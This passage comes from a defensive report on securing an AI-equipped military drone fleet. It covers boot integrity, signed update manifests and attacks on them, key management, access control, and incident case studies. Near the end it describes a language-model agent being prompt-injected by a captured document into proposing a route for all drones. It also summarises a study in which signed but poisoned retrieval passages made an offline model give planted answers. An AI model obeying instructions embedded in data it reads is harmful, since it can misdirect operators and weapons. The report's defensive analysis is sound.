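| Tegra X2 glitch | Jetson TX2 and other products with the chip | The device on a workbench | Firmware cannot easily prevent it; owners can add physical protection or replace the module |
| Tesla Autopilot glitch | Tesla's driver-assistance computer | The computer on a workbench | Software cannot change how the chip reacts to a voltage drop, so treat existing units as exposed |
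| PKfail | PCs and servers from many manufacturers | Administrator access | Firmware updates that replace the test key |
| Starbleed | Xilinx 7-Series and Virtex-6 | The configuration interface | None for existing chips; restrict the interface or use a newer family |
| Start-up script flaw | Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor | The device in hand | Releases 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 |

### Deciding what happens when a check fails

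A failed check may indicate an attack, but a worn-out storage chip or an interrupted update is often the more likely cause. To allow for such faults, a Jetson chip can hold up to four complete copies of its boot software. According to NVIDIA, if one copy fails, the system restarts and tries the next. This lets a drone recover from a bad update, but an attacker could damage the newest copy on purpose to make the drone start an older one with known flaws. Rollback counters prevent this by making the chip refuse old versions.

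The unit has to write its own rules for the later stages. If the weights fail their check, a sensible rule is to start the drone without the detector, tell the operator, and use it as an ordinary camera drone. If the operating system fails, the drone should stay on the ground until a technician reinstalls it. The drone should never load an unchecked file, even if no checked one is available, since an attacker could otherwise defeat the whole chain of checks by deleting a file.

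Restarts during flight also need a rule. A brief loss of power can restart the AI computer in the air, and checking its software then lengthens the time the aircraft flies without a detector. Many drones have a separate flight controller that keeps them in the air during the restart, but the unit should confirm this before relying on it.

### Accepting a drone from the manufacturer

Secure boot checks software only at start-up, so a drone that started with approved software can pick up malware by radio ten minutes later and fly the rest of its mission with it. The next restart removes malware that lives only in memory. If the system partition has a signed hash, restarting also defeats malware that replaced a system program, as Infamous Chisel did on Android devices. Many field devices run for weeks without restarting, so the unit should schedule restarts.

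The acceptance tests below therefore cover only the start-up process. The unit can read the fuses on all 200 drones from Linux, using a script NVIDIA supplies. The unit should try the deliberately damaged files on a few spare drones.

| Check | How to test it | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses set | Read the key hash and the SecurityMode fuse | The hash matches a key the unit or its supplier controls, and SecurityMode is 1 |
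| Signatures enforced | Offer the drone an unsigned bootloader, then one signed with the wrong key | It refuses both |
| Chain reaches the AI | Change one byte in the kernel, runtime, accelerator firmware, weights and settings, one at a time | The drone detects every change |
| Debug ports closed | Connect to the debug port, serial console and setup menu | No access without the unit's credentials |
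| Test keys absent | Compare all keys and fuse values with those in NVIDIA's instructions and with the defaults | No matches |
| Spare keys ready | Confirm that the factory burned all three key hashes | The unit can cancel a stolen key, and the third private key is offline |
| Identity unique | Compare machine IDs across the fleet | No duplicates, since NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) describes an insecure Jetson default that affects devices sharing an ID |
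| Measurements recorded | Read the TPM registers after a normal start and after a changed one | The values are not all zeros, and they differ |
| Release current | Compare the installed version with NVIDIA's latest security bulletin | No known start-up flaw, or a written reason for accepting one |
| Failure behaviour defined | Damage each stage and watch what the drone does | It follows the written rule and alerts the operator |

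NVIDIA lists a fuse for Orin that disables the processor's debug interface, but none of its worked examples sets that fuse. A manufacturer that copies an example and then burns the SecurityMode fuse may be unable to set the debug fuse afterwards, so the unit should require the debug fuse in the contract before production begins.

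## Verifying updates to software and models

A signature stays valid even after the software it covers turns out to be flawed. Suppose the unit signed a release in June that contained NVIDIA's faulty start-up script, then issued a repaired one in September. Anyone who kept the June release can still try to install it on a drone. If the drone checks only the signature, the installation will succeed, and secure boot will start the flawed release as usual.

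In *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (RFC 9019), Moran (2021) calls an update "authorized remote code execution" because the device runs whatever the update process delivers. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet. The drone needs to check who approved the files, whether they are current, and whether they belong together on this type of drone.

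### Attacks that use genuine files

In a rollback attack, the attacker makes a device install an older release than the one it has, usually to bring back a known flaw. An enemy could also roll a detector back to a model that it has copied from a captured drone and learned to fool. Models therefore need rollback protection even if nobody has found a bug in them.

In a replay attack, an attacker resends a genuine message after it has served its purpose. The attacker could make a drone repeatedly reinstall its current release, which drains the battery and may undo recent settings. They could also resend an old status report to mislead the update server about what the drone is running.

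In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending a device, such as a drone, the same outdated information. The device doesn't detect that a newer release exists, so it installs nothing and keeps its flaw.

A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files from different releases. Suppose release 41 lists the vehicle types as "truck, launcher, radar" and release 42 lists them as "launcher, truck, radar". A drone with the new weights and the old list would report every launcher as a truck, although nobody had altered either file.

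A manifest, the signed list stating which files, versions and devices an update covers, can stop all four. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, also known as RFC 9124, explain which threat each field addresses. For the drone, the main ones are:

| Attack | Field in the manifest | What the drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Sequence number | The number is not below the highest it has accepted |
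| Replay of an update | Sequence number | The number is strictly higher than the current one |
| Freeze | Expiry time | The expiry time has not passed |
| Mix-and-match | Hashes of all the files, and any other manifests the update depends on | Every file belongs to the same approved set |
| Update meant for another device | Vendor and class identifiers | Both match its own |

RFC 9124 requires devices to reject only updates with a lower sequence number than the current release, so a replay of that release would be accepted. Reinstalling the current release is useful for repairing a damaged installation, but a device can allow only technicians to do this and otherwise require a higher number.

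### One update from download to commit

Suppose a drone is running release 41 and the unit publishes release 42. A careful update goes as follows:

1. Fetch the manifest. The drone downloads this small file first and stops at a fixed size limit, so that an attacker can't fill its storage with endless data.
2. Check the signers. The drone confirms that enough authorised keys signed the manifest.
3. Check the version. It compares 42 with the number in its rollback counter, which is 41.
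4. Check the expiry time against a trusted clock.
5. Check the target device. The class identifier can cover the hardware revision and the version of the runtime library. This matters for a detector because a file packaged by one version of TensorRT may not run on another.
6. Download the files and compare their sizes and hashes with the manifest.
7. Install them on a spare partition. Release 41 stays intact, so a power cut leaves the drone with something to run.
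8. Restart into release 42 and test it. The start-up checks run again, and the detector has to find the right vehicles in a few stored pictures. The drone also tests its camera and radio.
9. Commit or revert. If the tests pass, the drone makes release 42 its normal choice. If they fail or the drone hangs, a timer restarts it into release 41.
10. Advance the rollback counter to 42.

*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires the device to verify the signature before it reads any other part of the manifest. The program that reads manifests may have bugs, which an attacker could exploit with an unsigned file.

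The drone has to advance the counter last. If it did so before testing and release 42 then crashed, it would reject release 41 and have nothing to run. If it never advanced the counter, an attacker could reinstall release 41 at any time. The unit can choose how long to wait between committing a release and advancing the counter. For a release that fixes a serious flaw, the drone should advance the counter as soon as the tests pass. For a retrained detector, it may be worth flying a few missions first, while the old model is still available, in case the new one does badly over real terrain.

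The draft by Moran and colleagues lets a device fall back to its next most recent valid manifest if the newest release crashes or stops responding. An attacker could exploit this to bring back an old release, as with the Jetson's spare copies of its boot software. Advancing the counter prevents this, but if the new release fails later, the drone needs a technician or a small recovery program that can only fetch updates.

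The counter needs protection, because malware with root access can set it back if it is an ordinary file. A counter made of fuses can't be set back, but it runs out. A simple one with 32 fuses allows 32 increases, or about three a year over ten years. A unit that retrains its detector every week would use up all 32 in about seven months. It could instead reserve the fuses for releases that fix security flaws and keep the detector's counter in storage that only the trusted execution environment can write to.

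### Dividing the power to sign

If one key can approve any release, anyone who steals it controls the fleet. The Update Framework, a specification begun in 2009, divides that power among four roles. Its central ideas came from research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the key | What a thief could do with this key alone |
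|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline | Replace every other role's keys |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the release files | Offline | Approve a malicious file, but not make drones see it as current |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current targets lists | Offline | Very little, because the timestamp role must confirm each snapshot |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online | Hide new releases until the current snapshot expires |

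A drone checks the root file first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and finally the release. The snapshot file prevents mix-and-match attacks between separately signed lists, such as one for the detector and another for the operating system. The timestamp key must stay on a connected server because a program uses it automatically, but a thief can do little harm with it.

The Update Framework addresses the fast-forward attack, in which an intruder raises the version numbers so far that later genuine updates look old. After the owner replaces the stolen timestamp or snapshot keys, devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and start from the new ones. A drone can't reset a version counter made of fuses, so it should limit how far one update can advance that counter.

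Uptane adapts these roles to vehicles, which may contain dozens of computers from different suppliers. It uses two servers. The Image repository holds all approved files, and the Director checks what is installed on a particular vehicle and signs a list of what it should install next. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if the details from both servers match. An intruder who controls only the Director can therefore choose among approved files but can't add a malicious one.

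Smaller computers in the vehicle may check only the Director's list. According to Uptane, a computer limited to this partial check has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". A drone's motor controllers could have the same limit, so the unit should ask the manufacturer which parts can make all the checks.

The standard was written for ground vehicles, but Uptane suggests that it could also suit military vehicles and autonomous aircraft. The second server is probably not worth running for 200 identical drones. It makes more sense for armoured vehicles with different equipment, where somebody has to work out which files each vehicle needs.

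The IETF's Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) group focuses on the device. RFC 9019 describes the overall process, RFC 9124 lists what a manifest must contain, and the manifest's file format was still a draft in June 2026. A SUIT manifest contains short commands such as "check the vendor", "fetch" and "copy", which even a very small computer can follow. It can be delivered with the update on a USB stick, which suits a unit that services its drones from laptops. The unit could use The Update Framework to establish which release is current and a SUIT manifest to install it.

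A device can also require signatures from two organisations. Moran describes equipment that rejects an update unless both the firmware's author and the device's operator have signed it. In RFC 9124, Moran and colleagues give a safety reason for this, which is that a manufacturer might remove a feature without knowing that the owner's safety depends on it. Foundries.io, which hosts an update service, describes a working version in *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, where updates to customers' production devices need signatures from both the company's online key and the customer's offline key. If a military unit held the second key, neither the manufacturer of its drones nor an intruder on the manufacturer's servers could change the drones' software without the unit's approval.

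Long-lived equipment may also still be in use when its signature method is no longer secure, because a large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use. Moran recommends quantum-resistant signatures for start-up code that nobody can change later. This matters more for a vehicle that will serve for thirty years than for an attack drone that flies once.

### How much safer two keys are than one

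Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance of stealing any particular signing key in a given year. If one key is enough to approve a release, the yearly risk of a forged approval is 2 percent.

Now suppose that three people each hold a key and every release needs two signatures. The thief succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three. If the thefts are independent, the probability is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184

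That is about 0.12 percent, or roughly one seventeenth of the risk with a single key. The unit can also lose one key and still sign updates. Requiring all three signatures would lower the risk of theft further, but one broken or missing key would then stop every update.

The calculation assumes that the owner discovers and replaces any stolen key by the end of the year. If thefts go unnoticed for ten years, each key has about an 18 percent chance of having been stolen by then, and the chance that a thief has at least two of the keys rises to almost 9 percent. The unit should therefore replace its keys regularly, even if it does not suspect a theft.

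Keeping the keys on one server breaks the assumption of independence. An intruder who gets into the server gets all three, so if the chance of that is 2 percent a year, the two-signature rule achieves nothing. Even a 1 percent chance of a break-in that exposes all three keys would raise the total risk to about 1.1 percent, nine times the figure calculated for independent keys. Three laptops managed through the same administrator's account have a similar weakness.

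A hardware security module uses a key without revealing it, but Moran and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a server connected to the module can still use the module to sign malicious updates. They recommend preparing manifests for large or critical fleets on a protected machine, such as one with no network connection. The Update Framework also requires the drone's software to count only one signature per key, since otherwise a thief could sign twice with the same key. If an intruder corrupted the release during the build, all three people may sign it without knowing.

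### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

An experiment published in October 2026 shows how much a signature check can miss. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a language model with no network access on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The model looked up its answers in a "knowledge pack" containing 950 short passages and a search index. The researchers updated these packs, not the model's weights, but the manifest worked much like one for a detector.

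The first design checked only for a signature from any trusted key and for matching file hashes. It was compared with a fuller design that also checked the sequence number, expiry time, compatibility and whether the owner had revoked (cancelled) the signing key.

| Attack | Signature and hashes only | Fuller design |
|---|---|---|
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
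| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older pack (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current pack issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |

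The signature and hash checks took a median of 4.4 milliseconds. In the later comparison, the basic version took 4.53 milliseconds and the fuller design 4.55, so the extra checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Preparing the passages for the search index took almost 29 minutes on the same device, so the researchers recommend building packs elsewhere. Larger files take longer to hash, but the delay is negligible for a small detector.

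The fuller design's perfect score is limited evidence of its security, because Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose attacks that matched its checks. They also found a mistake in their first version during a review. It accepted a signature from any key on the device's list, including the revoked one, but checked for revocation using the key name written in the manifest, so an attacker could sign with the revoked key and name the current one. They fixed the mistake and repeated the tests. A unit that buys an update system should try the same attack on it.

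The result depends on several assumptions that the researchers did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, and the device must install exactly the bytes it checked and cope with a crash halfway through the update. A captured drone or an unreliable battery would expose faults of this kind.

One further pack passed every check in both designs. The researchers had added 150 false passages to it, aimed at 30 questions the model had previously answered correctly, and then signed it with the current key. With this pack, the model answered none of the questions correctly, giving the planted answer to 14, declining to answer 15 and giving a different wrong answer to one.

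### Drones that have been offline for weeks

A drone that went into storage with release 30 may come out when its unit is on release 42. An attacker could then offer it release 35, which has a known flaw. The update would pass the signature check because its signature is genuine, and it would pass the rollback counter because 35 is higher than 30. RFC 9124 describes this attack and relies mainly on the manifest's expiry time to stop it.

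That check depends on the drone's clock being right. The clock may have stopped when the battery ran flat, and an enemy who fakes satellite signals may be able to set it wrongly. If the clock is behind, the drone may accept an expired manifest, and if an attacker sets it far ahead, the drone will reject genuine ones. According to Uptane, a vehicle's computers need a fairly recent time as soon as they are switched on, to prevent freeze attacks.

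For the example fleet, the ground station could send a signed time to each drone before an update. The message should include a random number that the drone has just chosen, so that an attacker can't replay an old message. The drone should also store the latest signed time it has accepted and never set its clock earlier than that. If no trusted time is available, the technician can compare the expiry date on the screen with a calendar. Moran and colleagues suggest this kind of user check, but warn that it fails if the user is the attacker.

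A shorter expiry time improves security but requires more frequent signing. Toradex, a maker of embedded computers with an update service based on Uptane, gives 30 days as an example for the targets list when devices update over a network, and suggests longer periods for offline updates. With a 30-day limit, an attacker can hide a new release for at most 30 days before the drone detects that its information is out of date. But somebody has to take the offline key out of the safe and sign a new list about twelve times a year, compared with twice for a 180-day limit. USB sticks prepared for remote teams would also expire after a month.

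A drone with an expired manifest should refuse to install that update but still be able to fly. Otherwise an enemy could ground the fleet by jamming its updates for long enough. After six weeks in storage, a drone will always have expired information, so an expiry warning is a reason to connect it to a trusted ground station before its next mission, not proof of an attack.

Key revocations reach offline drones late. If a thief steals a signing key on Monday and the unit cancels it on Tuesday, a drone in storage will still accept the key until someone next connects the drone. During that time, a compromised maintenance laptop could install a release signed by the thief. Requiring two signatures reduces the danger because the thief would need a second key.

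The Update Framework lets outdated devices catch up one root file at a time. A drone with version 3 of the root file must fetch versions 4, 5 and 6 in sequence, and each version needs enough signatures from the previous version's keys and enough from its own. This shows that the old keyholders approved the new ones. A USB stick used to update drones in storage must therefore carry every intermediate root file, and the drone must process these files before it checks any software.

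A malicious laptop could still withhold the new root files. The short-lived timestamp would normally expose this, unless the thief also had the timestamp key. Toradex recommends that root files last one to three years, so a stolen key could remain usable for a long time if the unit relied on the root file's expiry. After a known theft, the unit should bring stored drones to a trusted ground station without waiting for their next service.

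### The attack on the "1001" firmware servers

In July 2025 attackers broke into the servers that distributed "1001", modified firmware that made DJI's consumer drones more useful to Russian forces by removing the manufacturer's flight limits and making the drones harder to mislead with false satellite signals. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front developed the firmware and supplied service centres with laptops to install it. By August 2024 more than 400 centres offered the service, according to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*.

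The attackers displayed false messages on the terminals and then shut down the system. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers said nobody had compromised the firmware itself and called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". They later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

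The developers nevertheless told the service centres to stop using the terminals. Intruders who could put a message on a terminal might have been able to do more with it, and the developers could not immediately tell which terminals were safe. The centres needed the terminals to install the firmware, so distribution stopped even though the developers believed the firmware was sound.

The pause may have mattered militarily. Shakirov calculates from the group's own figures that the centres were converting about 560 drones a day that spring, so a week without terminals would have delayed almost 4,000. But outside experts have questioned the group's totals, and Russian forces could use other modified firmware. The assurance about malicious code comes from developers who had an interest in keeping their users' confidence, and a check covering one week would not reveal earlier tampering with the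 firmware.

Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote, but he thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess. In February 2024 an attack on another Russian volunteer project, COS Project, had prevented users from updating their drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence service and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine both claimed responsibility for it.

Moran and colleagues argue that if the author signs each release and the device verifies it, an attacker who controls a server in between can at most block updates. The 1001 case shows that blocking updates can itself be disruptive. The example unit should therefore prepare a second way to deliver them, using clean laptops that never connect to the update server and signed releases on USB sticks. The drones would check these releases as usual, so the unit could keep working while investigators examined the server.

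### Patching quickly or testing first

Delaying a patch gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, but a bad update can ground working drones. The Jetson release that fixed two flaws also caused camera problems. The start-up test would detect a dead camera, but probably not one that fails only when it gets hot.

After the first trial on ten drones, the unit could update fifty more and then the remaining 140. If a fault affects one drone in twenty, a trial on ten has about a 40 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95^10), and a trial on thirty about 79 percent. Ten drones are enough to catch a fault that affects most of the fleet, but a clean result is weak evidence that rarer faults are absent. The trial drones should therefore include the oldest hardware and every type of camera.

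How long to test an update before installing it on every drone depends on the access an attacker needs to exploit the flaw it fixes. If the attacker can do it by radio, every drone in range is exposed, so a day's trial on ten drones is probably enough. If the attacker needs physical possession of a drone, the exposure grows with the number captured. A unit that loses two drones a week would lose about four unpatched ones during a two-week trial. That may be acceptable if each drone has its own keys, but not if the flaw reveals something the attacker can use against the other drones.

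A new detector usually deserves a longer trial than a security patch. The old model rarely becomes useless overnight, and a retrained one may do worse over terrain that was missing from its test images. The exception is when the enemy has found a camouflage that defeats the current model, because the enemy can then evade detection until the model is replaced.

In either case, the unit should avoid updating all its drones just before an operation. It can leave some on the old release until the others have flown real missions, and keep the drones that still have the flaw away from places where the enemy could exploit it. If the flaw can be exploited by radio across the whole front, there may be nowhere safe to fly them, and the unit will have to choose between flying with the flaw and relying on a barely tested update.

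## Controlling who and what can use the system

Signed updates control which software a drone runs, but someone with a valid login can still misuse approved software. An enemy with a stolen password could watch the drone's video, and a dishonest technician could raise the detector's confidence threshold. Owners limit this misuse with three controls. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, authorisation determines whether the request is allowed, and logging records the request and its outcome.

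Suppose a maintainer logs in with a genuine smartcard and opens live video from every drone in the fleet. Authentication has worked, but if the maintainer's job doesn't involve live video, authorisation has failed, and without a log nobody will find out. A log is also of little use without good authentication. If ten technicians share a password, the log can show that one of them changed a threshold, but not which one.

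Machines and programs, including AI agents, need the same controls as people. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses steps and carries them out through other software. In the example fleet, each ground station might have an agent that reads incoming reports and suggests new routes.

| User | Proof of identity | Limit on access | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Hardware token and PIN | The station's 25 drones | Who gave each command |
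| Maintainer | Hardware token and PIN, on a registered laptop | Drones booked in for service | Which files changed on which drone |
| Vendor | A named account for each employee | One task, with access that ends automatically | Everything the employee viewed or changed |
| Service, such as the update server | Its own key | One type of request to one other machine | Which program made the request |
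| Drone | A key unique to that drone | Its own footage, reports and updates | Which drone sent each frame |
| AI agent | Its own identity, never an operator's login | No more than the operator it assists may do | Whether a person or the agent chose the action |

Vendor accounts are easy to forget, so an engineer from a drone's manufacturer who needs access for an hour may keep it for years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns of a similar problem with machine accounts that stay active after the owner retires the machine.

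### An access matrix for the drone fleet

An access matrix is a table of users and actions that lets the owner quickly see who may do what. It should follow the rule of least privilege, which means each user gets only the access their job requires.

| User | View video | Change the threshold | Load a model | Sign a release | Command a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Own station's drones | Within signed limits | No | No | Own station's drones |
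| Mission commander | Drones on the mission | Within signed limits | No | No | Recall only |
| Maintainer | Test video on the ground | No | Signed releases only | No | Ground tests only |
| Release keyholder | No | Sets the limits in a signed release | No | With a second keyholder | No |
| Manufacturer's engineer | In a session the unit opens | No | No | No | No |
| Update server | No | No | Signed releases only | No | No |
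| AI agent | Own station's drones | May propose | No | No | May propose |

Under this matrix, nobody can both sign and load a release, so an enemy who bribes a maintainer can get only approved models onto a drone.

The drone or the server has to enforce these limits itself. If the operator's screen only hides the "load model" button, malware on the ground station can still send the command. A tester can check this by attempting each of the 19 actions marked "No". Conditional entries such as "Own station's drones" take more work, because every drone has to store which station it currently belongs to, and somebody has to update that record when the drone changes station.

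The matrix also needs protection, since an administrator who can edit it could grant themselves every permission. Changes should require a second person's approval and leave an entry in a log that the administrator can't delete.

### The US Army's battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new system for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including the data company Palantir. Anduril had a version running in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

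BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries Reuters' account of an internal Army memo about a prototype of the system. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in the memo on 5 September 2025 that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of their security clearance or what their job required. The system kept no log of what users did. Chiulli thought an adversary could gain lasting access undetected.

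The platform also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. It was unclear how many of those were serious, because code scanners often flag faults that no attacker could reach. Open access made any serious fault worse, because an attacker who took over a weather application, for example, might also have been able to read the artillery's data.

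Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That could be true, but it doesn't address the complaints about open access, missing logs and other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the report had helped the Army to rank and reduce the risks. These replies don't contradict the memo's account of the system when Chiulli wrote it. The prototype stage is the right time to find such faults, but outsiders had no way to check that they had been fixed.

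By the summer of 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams continue to scan the software afterwards, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences during tests. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of compromise. Axios does not report what they found, so the episode is evidence that the quarantine works but not that it stopped an attack.

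These measures address the complaint about unassessed applications. There is much less public evidence on data access and logging. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Army leaders described identity and access management as key to NGC2 at a conference soon after the memo, but they were stating priorities.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did not settle the matter either, because it made no finding on access control. GAO's *Army Modernization*, published in August 2026, examined how the Army was developing NGC2 and whether it could extend the system across the service. It found that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would receive NGC2 each year up to 2032, and no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost, though the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for it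 in fiscal 2026 alone. It also reported that, after a test in January and February 2026, the Army's evaluators listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the priorities for future tests, so some of that work remained to be done about five months after the memo.

The Army has begun to field NGC2 anyway. In a July statement, *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026), it declared the system "ready to scale", while the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized". III Armored Corps was receiving a baseline version by September, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October to build applications.

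Chiulli, by then acting chief information officer, launched an automated checking service for vendors' code the same month. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, says the service aims to give companies a result within minutes, whereas the existing approval process often takes months. Faster checks should help with the growing number of applications, but they don't control which soldiers can open which data once an application is running. A buyer of a similar system should therefore ask for a separate demonstration of those access controls.

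### One support account at Verkada

The 2021 break-in at the camera company Verkada began with a support server that the company had misconfigured and left open to the internet. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, the server stored administrator credentials. The attackers used them to get into the support staff's tool for viewing customers' cameras.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), this "Super Admin" account put more than 150,000 live cameras within the intruders' reach, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prison cells. Verkada calculated that the intruders had viewed video or images from 97 customers and could have accessed at most 4,530 cameras through the support tool, about 3 percent of the total. The larger number better measures the failure of the access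 control, because only the intruders' time and interest limited the smaller one.

A support engineer solving a customer's problem normally needs access only to that customer's cameras. Verkada had about 6,000 customers, so an account limited to one of them would have exposed about 25 cameras on average. Similarly, if a manufacturer offers remote support for all 200 drones in the example fleet, an account limited to one ground station would expose only the 25 drones that station controls.

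Verkada learned of the break-in when a news outlet asked for comment. It then cut off the attackers within two hours, which suggests that the main delay was in noticing them. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company had no central logging or alerts, although it had received two warnings. In December 2020 another intruder had taken over an old server used to build firmware, and Verkada's hosting provider noticed more than two weeks later. Investigators could not tell whether that intruder had taken data, because the logs were inadequate. They told Verkada to stop sharing accounts and to replace its credentials. A second review, in February 2021, found serious gaps in how Verkada controlled administrators' privileges, a month before the larger break-in in March.

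Removing the shared account would not have fixed a separate flaw that an assessor found in July 2021. A faulty authorisation check let attackers retrieve video belonging to other organisations, and a customer with a valid password could in principle have exploited it.

Verkada settled the case in 2024. It agreed to set up a security programme with outside audits and to pay $2.95 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) states that the payment was for unlawful marketing emails, so Verkada was not fined for the security failures.

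The internet company Cloudflare was one of the affected customers. Cloudflare's *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* explains that a device in its offices gets no more access to its systems than one connecting from elsewhere, so control of a camera did not give the attackers access to the rest of those systems. The unit's ground stations should work the same way and require proof of identity from a laptop even when it is plugged into the station's own network.

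### Keys shared by every Unitree robot

Unitree is a Chinese company whose four-legged and humanoid robots are popular because they are fairly cheap. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that four of its models used the same built-in keys to authenticate Bluetooth connections. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that anyone with those keys could take full control of any of these robots within radio range. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without human help. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models.

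The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced it had completed most of the fixes.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts this design with Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot whose units each have their own key. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so it doesn't establish that Spot is secure overall.

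Unitree's other failures involved different controls. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a web service for an earlier model, the Go1, that had no authentication, so people could see live camera feeds without logging in. In 2026 the problem was authorisation. Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to an account without confirming that the account's holder owned the robot. Separate keys are of limited value if a server releases them without this check. The company added it in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, although owners of the G1 EDU model still had no confirmed firmware fix for two related flaws in late August.

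NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a fourth weakness, in the encryption that protects Unitree's firmware updates. Attackers could obtain the key material and use it to alter an update, which the robot would then accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026.

A shared key is especially dangerous for a unit that expects to lose drones. If each of the 200 drones has a 1 percent chance of capture in a given week, the unit will lose two a week on average, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. The unit would probably have to replace a shared key on every drone after the first week, but if each drone had its own key, it would only have to cancel the keys of the missing drones.

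### Giving each machine its own identity

The unit gives a drone its own identity by having it generate a public key and a matching private key during initial setup. The private key stays in protected storage on the drone. The unit signs a certificate, a short file that links the public key to the drone's serial number.

When the drone connects, the ground station sends it a random number. The drone signs the number with its private key, and the station checks the signature against the drone's certificate. The random number prevents an enemy from replaying an old signed message, as it does when the station sends the drone a signed time. The station should prove its identity to the drone in the same way, or the drone could connect to a false station set up by an enemy.

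The Canadian Centre recommends a unique identity for every AI system, and short-lived credentials where possible. For example, a drone could use its permanent key only to request a temporary credential that opens the video and upload services for 24 hours. If a thief copied that credential at a random moment, it would work for another 12 hours on average, compared with six months for a credential that lasts a year.

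An expiring credential also helps when nobody has reported a drone missing, because nobody has to cancel it. But an enemy who holds the drone may be able to use its permanent key to request another credential, so the unit should also require something the enemy lacks, such as a technician's approval at the ground station before each mission. For higher-security systems, the Canadian Centre also suggests issuing credentials only to devices that can prove they are in a trusted state.

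A drone that waits at a forward position for three days can't renew a 24-hour credential if jamming cuts its link. The unit should therefore set the credential's lifetime a little longer than the longest planned mission and accept the extra exposure. A drone with an expired credential should be unable to upload footage, but it should always obey an authenticated order to return.

Programs on the servers need identities too. If a developer writes a password into a program's code, anyone who can read the code can see the password, and changing it means issuing a new version of the program. The Canadian Centre advises owners to remove such passwords and to automate replacing and cancelling credentials. Automation matters for a fleet of this size because 200 drones with daily credentials need 1,400 renewals a week.

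### A rule-checker between the model and the action

Access rights limit which commands an AI agent can send, but the agent may still send a permitted command for a bad reason. Suppose an agent at a ground station reads a captured document that contains the sentence "send all drones to the northern bridge". If the agent uses a language model, it may treat that sentence as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection. Authentication and authorisation would not block the resulting route proposal, because the agent's identity is genuine and it has permission to propose routes.

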